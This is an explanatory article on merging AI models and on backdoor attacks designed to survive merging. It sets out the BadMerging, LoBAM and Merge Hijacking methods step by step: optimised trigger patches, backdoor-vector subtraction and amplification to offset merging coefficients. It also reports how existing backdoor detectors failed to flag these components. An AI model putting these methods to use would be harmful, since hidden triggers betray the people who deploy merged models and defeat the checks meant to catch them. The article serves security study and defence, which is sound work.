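# Malicious Components and Privacy Leakage in Merged AI Models

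## How models are merged and where the parts come from

Model merging makes a new AI model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to an input. Merging a model trained for mathematics with one trained for Japanese can produce a single model that does both reasonably well, without further training or access to the data used to train either one. People commonly take the component models from public sites where strangers upload them. Hidden behaviour in a component can pass into the merged model, which may also leak personal data that its components were trained on.

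Merging normally starts from a base model, which a company or laboratory has trained on a large general collection of text. Fine-tuning trains that model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A saved copy of a model's weights is called a checkpoint, and anyone can upload or download checkpoints on a model hub such as Hugging Face.

Full checkpoints are large, so many people share a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA leaves each of the model's large weight matrices W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses W + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026), public fine-tunes of language models are commonly shared as LoRA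 adapters.

### The merging formula

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, supplied much of the vocabulary. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, entry by entry, and call the list of differences a task vector, τ. For a LoRA adapter, the products s·B·A already are the differences. A merge adds the task vectors back to the base model, each multiplied by a number:

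θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ τᵢ

Here θ is a complete list of weights, τᵢ is the task vector of component i, and λᵢ is its merging coefficient, which the person merging the models chooses. With one component and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model.

In a toy example, the base model has two weights, (1.00, 2.00). Component A has the weights (1.40, 1.90), so its task vector is (0.40, −0.10). Component B has (0.90, 2.50), so its task vector is (−0.10, 0.50). With both coefficients at 0.5, the first merged weight is 1.00 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 1.15 and the second is 2.00 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 2.20.

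Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out examples. That search takes a lot of computation when there are many components. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives: evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation, and methods that learn a separate coefficient for every layer.

This arithmetic is crude, but it has worked in experiments. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors for image classification kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and that adding eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A task vector can therefore carry a harmful behaviour as readily as a skill, and the same formula applies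 to both.

Part of the explanation is that the task vectors of different tasks can be nearly perpendicular. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between those of different image tasks, where 0 means perpendicular. Adding one task vector therefore barely moves the model along the direction of another. This helps the person merging, but it also helps an attacker, because benign components that point in other directions do little to cancel a malicious one.

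*Model Merging* (2026) states that all the components in a merge must be fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Models that start from the same weights share part of their training path, and it is usually possible to average them without ruining either. Averaging two networks with entirely separate training histories can make accuracy collapse. Researchers have methods for realigning such networks first, but these are used much less.

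### Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

The common merging methods differ in what they do to the task vectors before adding them. These steps determine how much of a malicious component remains in the merged model.

Simple averaging takes the mean of the components' weights. This is the same as setting every λ to 1/N for N components, so each component has less influence as N grows. In the toy example, it gives (1.15, 2.20), as above.

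Task arithmetic uses the same λ for all components, regardless of how many there are. Zhang and colleagues use the conventional 0.3, which would turn the toy model into (1.09, 2.12).

TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, tries to stop components from interfering with one another. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes (the top 20% in the default recipe) and set the rest to zero.
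2. Elect sign: for each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across components, and adopt the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

If the trimming step keeps one change out of two in the toy example, A retains 0.40 on the first weight and B retains 0.50 on the second. No signs conflict, and the average ignores zeros, so the merged model with λ = 1 is (1.40, 2.50). TIES keeps both large changes in full, whereas simple averaging would have halved them. TIES therefore does little to dilute a component that makes large changes to weights the others barely change.

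Ordinary users do benefit, but how much depends on the model and the merging method. On T5-large, a text model, Yadav and colleagues report average scores of 88.8 for the separate fine-tuned models, 59.6 for simple averaging, 73.5 for task arithmetic and 74.4 for TIES, with no tuning of λ. On the smaller T5-base, task arithmetic beat untuned TIES by 73.2 to 69.7.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE deletes each change in a task vector at random with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, it deletes about nine in ten changes and multiplies the rest by ten. This keeps the expected value of each change τ the same, because (1 − p) · τ/(1 − p) = τ, and the errors roughly cancel out over millions of weights. Task arithmetic, TIES or another method then merges the resulting task vectors.

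Using DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the changes in fine-tuned language models with little loss. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% did noticeable damage. The method also relies on fine-tuning having changed each weight only slightly, typically by less than 0.002. After prolonged further pre-training, changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. The procedure in the original paper drops changes at random, although Yang and colleagues' survey describes it as dropping them by size, as TIES does. Because the deletion is random, an attacker can't protect malicious changes by making them large. But anything a component encodes redundantly across many weights should survive, including behavior the person merging doesn't want.

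### The ordinary workflow

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve practitioners about how they choose models for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. The engineers first decide whether reuse suits the task, then search for candidates, evaluate them on their own problem, and deploy one. Most preferred to search a hub, and they commonly chose models from large technology companies. They complained about missing documentation and models that performed worse than advertised. The interviewees were reusing single models, whereas someone merging models has to choose each component, and specialised fine-tunes often come from individuals rather than large companies.

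Some merges draw on many candidate models. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for checkpoints compatible with their own fine-tuned text models and found 427. They tried adding each checkpoint's task vector and kept the one that scored best on held-out data. The average score on four tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The experiments in *Model Merging* used 27 public models derived from Mistral-7B.

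Merging models takes little skill or hardware. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source tool that made it routine. The user writes a short recipe file that names the method, the input models and the coefficients, which may vary from layer to layer. MergeKit loads only the pieces of each model that it needs at a given moment, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Users can also merge models through a web interface by supplying a recipe, an access token and a name, and the site uploads the finished model to Hugging Face.

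Developers then test the merged model. Goddard and colleagues, for example, tested merges of Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. Their best medical merge, made with SLERP (which interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line), scored 39.2 on US medical licensing questions, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. They write that all their merges beat Meditron on the medical tests, but in their results the merge made with DARE and TIES scored 36.4 on the licensing questions, below Meditron's 38.4. These tests all measure ability, so a merge that misbehaved only when a rare phrase appeared in the input would get the same scores.

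Finally, the merged model goes back on the hub, where it can become a component of another merge. The mergekit-community page collects models that users made through the web interface. A typical upload there, *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, consists of 16.1 gigabytes of files, an automatically uploaded description and the MergeKit recipe, which records one step of the model's lineage.

### How large the supply is

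Jiang and colleagues analysed 63,182 model packages on Hugging Face for their 2023 study. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the site had more than 2 million public models and 13 million users by the end of 2025. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads, so a malicious upload that stays obscure will reach almost no one.

Adapters make up a large share of the newer material. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands". As a rough check, an undated Hugging Face table, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 225,716 adapters derived from the releases of twenty organisations, including 94,320 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Some of these adapters are for image generators, so the figure for language models alone is lower. The supply is still growing.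 Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives of all kinds, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026.

The scale of merging in 2026 is much less certain than the supply of parts. The same table has a column for merges, but it lists zero for all twenty organisations. That cannot be correct, because MergeKit had already helped to merge thousands of models by 2024. Hugging Face's spring review gives no total either.

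Older evidence of merging's popularity comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran. Yu and colleagues used DARE to make a merge that ranked first among models with 7 billion weights. Users came to see such results as a nuisance. In a discussion thread titled *Merge tags for MoE models*, one user proposed removing untrained combinations of models from the default list, which by their count would have removed the top three entries. Some security papers still describe merges as leading the ranking, but these past results are little evidence of how much merging is used now.

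Only some of the many public adapters are usable in a merge. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* started with the public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which then had more than any other base model, and kept 958 after discarding those with no licence information, unsafe file formats, unusual features or corrupt values. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) sampled 80 adapters by searching Hugging Face by base model, and only 6 passed its audit for the base model searched. The main fault was that an adapter had been made for a different base model, often a neighbouring version, with which it may work perfectly well. The search ranking also biased the sample. Even so, anyone who merges public adapters will often encounter ones that fail for innocent reasons, so a deliberately malicious adapter can easily go unnoticed.

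### Backdoors, leaks and how researchers score them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally. It appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a small patch in one corner that makes the model assign any picture to the attacker's chosen class. For a language model, it might be a word that makes the model produce a particular harmful answer. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants.

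A malicious component can weaken the merged model in general without containing a trigger. For example, it can make the model more likely to comply with requests it should refuse.

In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to get information out of a model. In PII extraction, the attacker prompts the model until it reproduces personally identifiable information (names, addresses, phone numbers) from its training data. In membership inference, the attacker only tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging if the data came from the patients of one clinic, because it reveals that someone was treated there. A membership test gives each record a score, and its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100%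 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

The term "poisoned model" can refer to two different problems, one of which is malware in the model file. Some checkpoint formats, including the pickle format that older PyTorch files use, can contain instructions that a computer executes while opening the file. An attacker can use this to run malware on the machine of anyone who loads the model, before they prompt or merge it. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only numbers and their labels, and hubs can scan files for suspicious code.

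A model's weights can make it respond badly to certain inputs without any malicious code. The file holds valid numbers in a safe format and loads harmlessly. The malicious behaviour is part of the task vector, so merging transfers it along with the rest of the vector. Malicious code, by contrast, attacks the computer that does the merging and is not part of the merge calculation.

Jiang and colleagues mention a hybrid attack, EvilModel, in which an attacker hides a malware program's bytes in a model's weights. Another program then extracts and reassembles them. Merging would probably garble the bytes because it changes the weights that encode them.

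### What the attacker controls

Most research on merging attacks shares one set of assumptions, which *BadMerging* set out in 2024. The attacker supplies exactly one component. All the others are benign, and the attacker doesn't know what they are, which merging method the victim will use or what coefficients the victim will set. Splitting the formula shows the difficulty:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ_adv τ_adv + Σ λᵢ τᵢ (over the benign components)

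The attacker chooses only τ_adv. This component must perform well at its advertised task for others to merge it, and the merged model must also perform well for them to keep it. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who either publishes the component on a hub with claims of excellent performance or is one of several companies that have agreed to pool their models.

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumptions to language models and describes the attacker's resources in more detail. The attacker has data for the advertised task and a small set of attack examples, and can practise on simulated merges with coefficients drawn from a common range. The defender can inspect every submitted task vector and the entire merged model.

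In theory, this attacker is weak, even compared with one in federated learning, where many parties train a model together over repeated rounds and a malicious party can watch the shared model and adjust. In practice, the attacker knows more about the merge than this suggests. The base model is known, because a component is useless without it. Papers report the usual coefficients and trimming levels, and many published recipes on hubs show what people actually use. A more generous assumption in the attacker's favor is that the victim has already chosen the malicious component from all those on offer, which is where the experiments begin.

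## The first backdoors built to survive merging, 2024

The first test results were reassuring for anyone who merges models, because merging made existing backdoors much less effective. For *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues used four established methods to plant backdoors in image classifiers, then merged each backdoored model with five clean ones. Before merging, three of the four backdoors worked on every triggered picture and the fourth on 89%. After merging, the success rate of BadNets, the oldest method, never exceeded 5%. Dynamic Backdoor, which adjusts its trigger during training, did best, with between 3% and 28% depending on the merging method and the task. The paper's introduction puts all existing attacks under 20%, which its own results slightly exceed. Ansh Arora and colleagues reported the same pattern at about the same time and proposed merging as a way to clean suspect models.

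### Why ordinary backdoors fade

Merging can disable a backdoor because the merging coefficient, λ, shrinks its effect. Suppose a classifier picks the attacker's class whenever a certain score is above zero. A picture normally scores −1, and the backdoor adds 2 when the trigger is present. In the component on its own, where λ is 1, the score is −1 + 2 = 1 and the attack works. Task arithmetic at λ = 0.3 scales down the whole task vector, including the backdoor, so the score is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and the attack fails. To succeed, the backdoor would have to add more than about 3.3 before scaling, or more than 10 in an average of ten components, where λ is 0.1.

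Merging shrinks the component's intended skill by the same factor as the backdoor, but the skill can survive when the backdoor doesn't. A likely reason is that the base model already has some of the skill. On the six tasks in Zhang and colleagues' standard merge, the unmodified base model averaged 59% accuracy, and merging raised this to 76.5%. The base model has no existing response to an arbitrary patch, and the benign components don't add one because nobody trained them on the trigger.

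All of these experiments used CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder V turns a picture x into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the text encoder T does the same for the name of each class. The score of class i is the similarity of the two:

score_i(x) = ⟨V(x), T(cᵢ)⟩

The model predicts the class with the highest score. People who fine-tune CLIP for merging normally don't change the text encoder, so the components differ only in their image encoders.

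The toy sum treats the score as a straight-line function of λ. This simplifies how a neural network behaves, but the approximation is better than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of triggered pictures while they varied the attacker's coefficient. At λ = 1 the embeddings sat in one tight cluster, which the model classified as the attacker's class. At λ = 0 they were scattered according to what the pictures showed. Between these values, each embedding moved gradually from one position to the other.

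Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build a defence on a general version of this regularity, known as cross-task linearity. If f is the output of some layer, and θ₁ and θ₂ are two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, then

f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α f(θ₁) + (1 − α) f(θ₂)

for any α between 0 and 1. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights, so the approximation is best for light fine-tuning.

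### BadMerging's two stages

BadMerging, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in October 2024, is a backdoor attack designed to survive merging. The attacker can't choose λ but can expect it to lie between 0 and 1, so the attack is designed to work at both ends of that range, and then at the points between them.

At λ = 0 the merged model contains nothing from the attacker, so the trigger has to work without any help. In the first stage, the attacker searches for a small patch t that makes a clean model misread almost any picture:

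minimise over t: Σ CE(M_base(x ⊕ t), c)

Here x ⊕ t is the picture with the patch on it, c is the class the attacker wants, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when the model gives c a high probability. Ideally the attacker would run this search on a merge of the benign components, but those are unknown, so the attacker uses the base model instead. This weakens the attack only slightly, because the task vectors of different tasks are nearly perpendicular. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the real benign task vectors, the success rate rose only from 98.1% to 100%.

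In the toy sum, a patch worth 1.2 on the base model would start the score at 0.2, already above zero. The component's backdoor would then raise the score further, even after λ has shrunk it.

The second stage deals with λ = 1, where the component dominates. The attacker fine-tunes it both to perform the advertised task accurately and to classify pictures with the patch as class c.

An attack that works at both ends can still fail in the middle, because the region of embeddings that the model assigns to class c has a curved boundary. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture whose embedding is inside the region at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but outside it at λ = 0.3. Their feature-interpolation loss addresses the gap. At each training step it blends two embeddings of the same triggered picture, one from the component and one from the base model, in a random proportion p:

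F = p · V_adv(x ⊕ t) + (1 − p) · V_base(x ⊕ t)

The loss is low only if the blend F also falls in class c. Blending embeddings takes less compute than blending weights, and approximates it well to the extent that cross-task linearity holds.

### Results on the attacker's own task

Zhang and colleagues used thirteen image datasets and three sizes of CLIP. Their standard merge combines the attacker's component, trained on CIFAR100 or ImageNet100 (both 100-class image datasets), with five clean components for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tested three more elaborate merging methods. RegMean keeps each layer's output close to that of the components, AdaMerging learns a coefficient for every layer from unlabelled images, and Surgery adds a small correction module to an AdaMerging model.

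With CIFAR100 as the attacker's task, the attack success rates (%) were:

| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 | 16.0 |
| BadMerging, optimised patch only | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| BadMerging, interpolation loss only | 100 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
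| BadMerging, complete | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

The method needs both halves to work well. The patch alone worked best with TIES and RegMean, which leave the merged model closer to the base model the attacker used to design the patch. On ImageNet100, the complete attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with every merging method.

When models were merged by task arithmetic without a CIFAR100 component, the patch alone fooled the merged model on 96% of CIFAR100 pictures. With an apparently clean CIFAR100 component in the merge, that fell to 18%. Clean fine-tuning for a task thus seems to remove most of the weakness that the patch exploits, and the malicious component restores it.

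Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor to the person merging the models. Average accuracy under task arithmetic was 76.5% for the clean merge and 76.4% for the backdoored one, and the differences were similarly small with the other merging methods.

### Attacking someone else's task

The results so far come from what Zhang and colleagues call an on-task attack, in which the attacker's chosen class belongs to the task that the malicious component advertises. In an off-task attack, the chosen class belongs to a task that another contributor supplies. For example, if someone merged an attacker's model for everyday objects with a benign model for traffic signs, the merged model would classify a 120 km/h sign carrying the patch as a stop sign. Off-task attacks are more worrying for anyone who assumes that a component can only damage the task it was chosen for.

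It is also harder to carry out because the attacker has only the name and a few pictures of the target class, and doesn't know the other classes in the task. Two additions to the attack make up for this.

The first addition is a list of shadow classes, random class names that stand in for the unknown ones. If a patch makes a picture look more like a stop sign to the model than like any of several hundred unrelated things, it will probably also work against the classes in the real task. The second is adversarial data augmentation. The attacker's few pictures already show the target class, so searching for a patch that turns them into that class would be pointless. The attacker therefore crops the pictures and alters them imperceptibly until the model misclassifies them, then searches for a patch that restores the correct classification.

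Tests with one part at a time support both additions. For a target class from the scenes dataset, a simple version of the attack with neither addition and no reference pictures had an average success rate of 81.7% over three merging methods. Using reference pictures alone lowered the rate to 59.4%. Augmenting them raised it to 96.5%, and shadow classes raised it to 99.7%. Shadow classes also keep the attack hidden by reducing the merged model's average loss of ordinary accuracy from 3.4 points to almost nothing.

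Off-task attacks using a CIFAR100 component succeeded 89% to 96% of the time for one car model, depending on the merging method, and 93% to 99% of the time for the stop sign. For a target class from the scenes dataset, the success rate was at least 99%. Cars are difficult targets because the dataset contains many similar models with similar names, and the rate for one alternative car class was only 87%.

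These attacks depend on the frozen text encoder. Because every contributor uses the same one, the embedding of the words "stop sign" is identical in all components and in the merged model, so the attacker knows which embedding the pictures should map to, even without seeing the traffic-sign model.

### How far the results hold

Zhang and colleagues report that the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time regardless of merging settings. This mostly holds, but on ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models, off-task success dropped to between 79% and 88%, while on-task success stayed between 94.5% and 100%. Raising the number of merged tasks from two to eight also lowered on-task success from 100% to 92.5% and off-task success from 97.2% to 93.8%. Dilution can't explain this decline because λ is fixed in task arithmetic, so the extra benign task vectors must be interfering with the backdoor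 a little.

One component can also carry several backdoors. With fifteen of them, each with its own patch and target class, average success was still 96.5%.

Results are less settled for merges of several models for the same task, made to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report attack success above 90% here too. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one BadMerging component with nine clean models for the same task at λ = 0.1. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on ImageNet100 but only 27% on CIFAR100, with large variation between runs. The two groups may have run slightly different attacks. For same-task merges, Zhang and colleagues design the patch on a clean model already fine-tuned for the task, while Pawlak and colleagues describe designing it on the base model. If that is the reason for the lower result, 27% is a fair estimate for an attacker who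 prepares for the wrong kind of merge.

Pawlak and colleagues also argue that BadMerging works because its patches exploit weaknesses already present in the base model. The patches had some effect even on merges of only clean models, while a fixed pattern, such as the one in BadNets, had none. The original BadMerging experiments also support this explanation, since the off-task patch still fooled the merged model between 49% and 64% of the time when the malicious component was left out. Removing that component would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the remaining weakness is in CLIP itself.

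### The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried

Zhang and colleagues tested four existing defences, none of which was made for merging.

- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and flags the model if one class stands out. It flags scores above 2. Backdoored merged models scored between 0.9 and 1.8, and clean ones 0.9 and 1.5.
- MM-BD looks for a class that the model can favour by an abnormally large margin. Its p-values were between 0.34 and 0.71, far above the 0.05 at which it reports a backdoor.
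- Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little to normal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues pruned the merged model until its accuracy on the target task fell below 50%, which made it useless. The attack lost about 11 points of success on CIFAR100 and less than one on ImageNet100.
- Scale-up checks each incoming picture at the time of use. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of clean pictures, it missed about 44% of triggered ones.

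Neural Cleanse and MM-BD also failed to identify the malicious component before merging. Zhang and colleagues count all four defences as failures. That is slightly too severe for Scale-up, which caught more than half of the attacks, but it also rejected one clean picture in ten, which few people would accept.

*BadMerging*'s standard trigger is a visible patch covering 1% to 1.5% of the image. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) counts this as a weakness, because a defence can look for the patch in the input. A variant that replaces the patch with an imperceptible change to the image is less open to this objection. In on-task tests, the variant succeeded between 94.5% and 98.5% of the time, while the best of three older invisible attacks succeeded 20% of the time.

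### LoBAM: the same attack with a LoRA adapter

*BadMerging* assumes that the attacker can fine-tune all of the model's weights. In *LoBAM* (November 2024), Yin, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with only a LoRA adapter trained. On ViT-L/14, where LoRA's savings matter most, BadMerging's on-task success fell from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to between 47% and 59%, depending on the adapter's rank. Off-task success fell from 98.3% to between 30% and 42%.

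They attribute this to the adapter changing the weights too little. Full fine-tuning for the on-task attack moved the model 129 units from the base, measured as a straight-line distance across all the weights, while the adapters moved it between 4 and 8. During merging, λ then shrinks this small backdoor further, which is the same dilution problem as before.

LoBAM's answer is to enlarge the backdoor before uploading it. The attacker trains two adapters from the same base model, a malicious one with BadMerging's objective and a benign one on clean data. The difference between the two should contain the backdoor and little else. The attacker multiplies this difference by a factor k greater than 1 and adds it to the benign version:

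θ_upload = θ_benign + k(θ_malicious − θ_benign)

At k = 1, this is the malicious model. In the toy sum, k = 2 doubles the backdoor's value from 2 to 4. At λ = 0.3, the backdoor then contributes 1.2 instead of 0.6, which raises the score from −0.4 to 0.2. The model's legitimate skill is in θ_benign, which k doesn't multiply.

Yin and colleagues justify the subtraction with an earlier finding that malicious fine-tuning mostly affects different layers from the ones used for the normal task. They also tried multiplying θ_malicious as a whole, and success fell below 1% once the factor exceeded 2. This comparison is weaker than it looks because their formula, as written, also multiplies the base model's weights, which would ruin almost any model. A fairer comparison would multiply only the malicious task vector.

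Yin and colleagues tested LoBAM on three groups of six tasks, merging each group with four methods. Under simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, LoBAM succeeded between 95% and 100% of the time, both on-task and off-task. Under AdaMerging, it succeeded between 71% and 90% of the time. In the same tests, BadMerging with an adapter succeeded between 10% and 66% of the time.

The number of merged models made little difference. Under task arithmetic, across the three groups and both kinds of attack, success rates were:

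| Models merged | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 98.9% |

These merges all used task arithmetic, so they don't show how LoBAM would fare in a simple average of many models.

By default, the benign contributors in these experiments fine-tuned all their models' weights. When they also used LoRA, LoBAM succeeded at least 98% of the time, even under AdaMerging. This makes sense, since benign components with small changes interfere less with an enlarged backdoor.

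### How conspicuous the enlarged component is

Enlarging the backdoor can make the malicious component stand out. As k grows, the attack's success levels off, but the component's distance from the base model keeps increasing. Yin and colleagues therefore search for a k that keeps the size of the uploaded model within a set range. At k = 6, the malicious component was 57 units from the base model, close to the 62 units for benign components. At k = 15, it was 158 units away, far enough that a simple limit on distance could have caught it.

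That comparison uses fully fine-tuned benign components. In the paper's own measurements, LoRA components were about 4 to 9 units from the base before enlargement, although those components were malicious. A component at 57 units would be conspicuous among ordinary adapters, so LoBAM may be easiest to notice there, which is also where it works best.

Yin and colleagues offer two other kinds of evidence that the attack is hard to detect. Neural Cleanse and Scale-up both gave scores below their detection thresholds. The weights of 60 benign and 20 malicious models also looked the same in t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Such plots are a weak test, since two groups that overlap in three dimensions can still be easy to separate in the full set of weights.

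A more basic gap is that LoBAM's main results include only attack success rates. They omit the accuracy of the uploaded component and the merged model on clean images, although the attack needs both to perform well on them.

### From picture labels to generated text

Both attacks were designed for image classifiers, which are an easier target. A classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, so the attacker only has to move an embedding across one boundary. The attacker can also estimate where that boundary is from the shared text encoder. Zhu and colleagues describe this frozen encoder as a linear prediction head, a fixed final step that turns features into class scores. Merging changes only the steps before it.

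A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers, and it feeds each token back in as input for the next. If merging changes the model slightly and one token comes out wrong, the rest of the answer may be completely different.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues expected that their two-stage method could extend to text generation, but left this for future work. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks on the language model Llama-3-8B to compare them with their own attack. They merged three components for text classification tasks, and the attacks had to make the model output a fixed word.

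BadMerging scored 0% both before and after merging. The training had never planted a working backdoor, so the experiment could not test whether one would survive a merge. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to the feature-interpolation loss, which they consider unsuited to models that generate text.

LoBAM planted a backdoor, but with an amplification factor of 2, its success rate fell from 100% before merging to 0.4% or less afterwards. With a factor of 3.5 the rate stayed at 100%, but the uploaded component performed so poorly that it would give the attacker away. Its accuracy on its own task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, was 0%, compared with about 81% for a clean component and roughly 50% for random guessing. Presumably the component had stopped giving usable answers. The merged model's accuracy at detecting hate speech in tweets also dropped, from 86% to 61%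 under task arithmetic.

Researchers promoting a rival method ran these tests, and someone who set out to adapt LoBAM to text might get better results. *RogueMerge* reports somewhat better results for LoBAM, whose backdoor succeeded 22.5% of the time on the kind of prompts used to build it and 51.9% on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues excluded BadMerging from that comparison as incompatible with text generation, although Zhang was also the lead author of the BadMerging study.

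## Attacks on merged language models, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, Yuan and colleagues presented Merge Hijacking at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and described it as the first backdoor attack on merging language models. They reported success rates of roughly 90% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues followed in June 2026 with RogueMerge, which covers backdoors and three other kinds of attack. When they tested a version of Merge Hijacking, its backdoor never worked after merging.

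### The four steps of Merge Hijacking

An attacker who targets an image classifier has to choose one of its classes as the target. With a language model, the attacker can choose a fixed output, such as an odd word, and train the model to produce it whenever the trigger appears, whatever the task. The hard part is finding a change to the weights that has this effect on tasks the attacker has never seen.

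Yuan and colleagues start with several small public datasets for different tasks, which stand in for the unknown tasks of the other components. They call these shadow data. The attacker fine-tunes the base model on them twice, once as they are and once with the trigger and the fixed output added to some examples. Subtracting one result from the other gives the backdoor vector:

v = θ_poisoned − θ_clean

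Both shadow models have learned the same tasks, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of that learning, and v should contain little besides the backdoor. LoBAM uses a similar subtraction, but with data for a single task.

The second step thins out the vector. The attacker ranks its entries by size and gives each a probability of survival, pⱼ, which is higher for larger entries:

v′ⱼ = vⱼ / pⱼ with probability pⱼ, and 0 otherwise

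DARE does much the same to task vectors, except that it treats large and small entries alike. Yuan and colleagues say their step removes noise from the backdoor vector. When they left it out, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 33%. The drop is surprisingly large, because dividing by pⱼ keeps the expected value of every entry the same. One possible reason is that the step also makes the vector longer. An entry of 1 that survives half the time becomes 2 when it does, so its average square rises from 1 to 2.

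In the third step, the attacker multiplies the thinned vector by a factor k greater than 1 and adds it to the base model:

θ_start = θ_base + k·v′

The enlargement makes up for the merging coefficient. With k = 2 and λ = 1/3, for example, the merged model would still contain two thirds of v′.

Finally, the attacker fine-tunes θ_start on the component's advertised task, again with some poisoned examples. Because the backdoor is already in place, this training can repair the damage the backdoor does to the model's performance. LoBAM instead adds its enlarged backdoor after the model has learned its task, which can wreck performance. The Merge Hijacking component scored 80.8% on its advertised task, the same as a clean one.

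Yuan and colleagues report that leaving out the last step did not weaken the backdoor, but the merged model's accuracy fell by 4 points on the attacker's own task and by 12 points on one of the tasks that a benign component supplied. These figures are evidence against their claim that the step mainly serves the attacker's task.

### What Yuan and colleagues found

The standard test merged three components, each trained on 500 examples. The attacker's component determined whether two sentences mean the same thing. One benign component determined whether a passage answers a question, and the other whether a tweet contains hate speech. Every task has a one- or two-word answer.

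Two of the four merging methods have not come up before. Model Breadcrumbs discards both the largest and the smallest changes in each task vector, and DELLA is a version of DARE that is more likely to drop small changes. The attack success rates (%), with the range across the three tasks, were:

| Base model | Task arithmetic | Model Breadcrumbs | DARE | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 91.8–92.6 | 94.0–94.6 | 95.4–96.8 |
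| Qwen-7B | 100 | 89.2–90.2 | 95.8–96.4 | 94.2–95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 89.2–90.2 | 93.2–93.6 | 94.0–94.4 |

Yuan and colleagues give no success rate for a clean merge, but it must be close to zero, because an ordinary BadNets backdoor with the same trigger and target scored 0% after every merge. Their DARE test was mild, since they dropped only 20% of the changes, and DARE can often remove 90% without harm. They did not test TIES.

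The merged model stayed useful. With Llama-3-8B and task arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.4% on the attacker's task and by at most one percentage point on the other two tasks.

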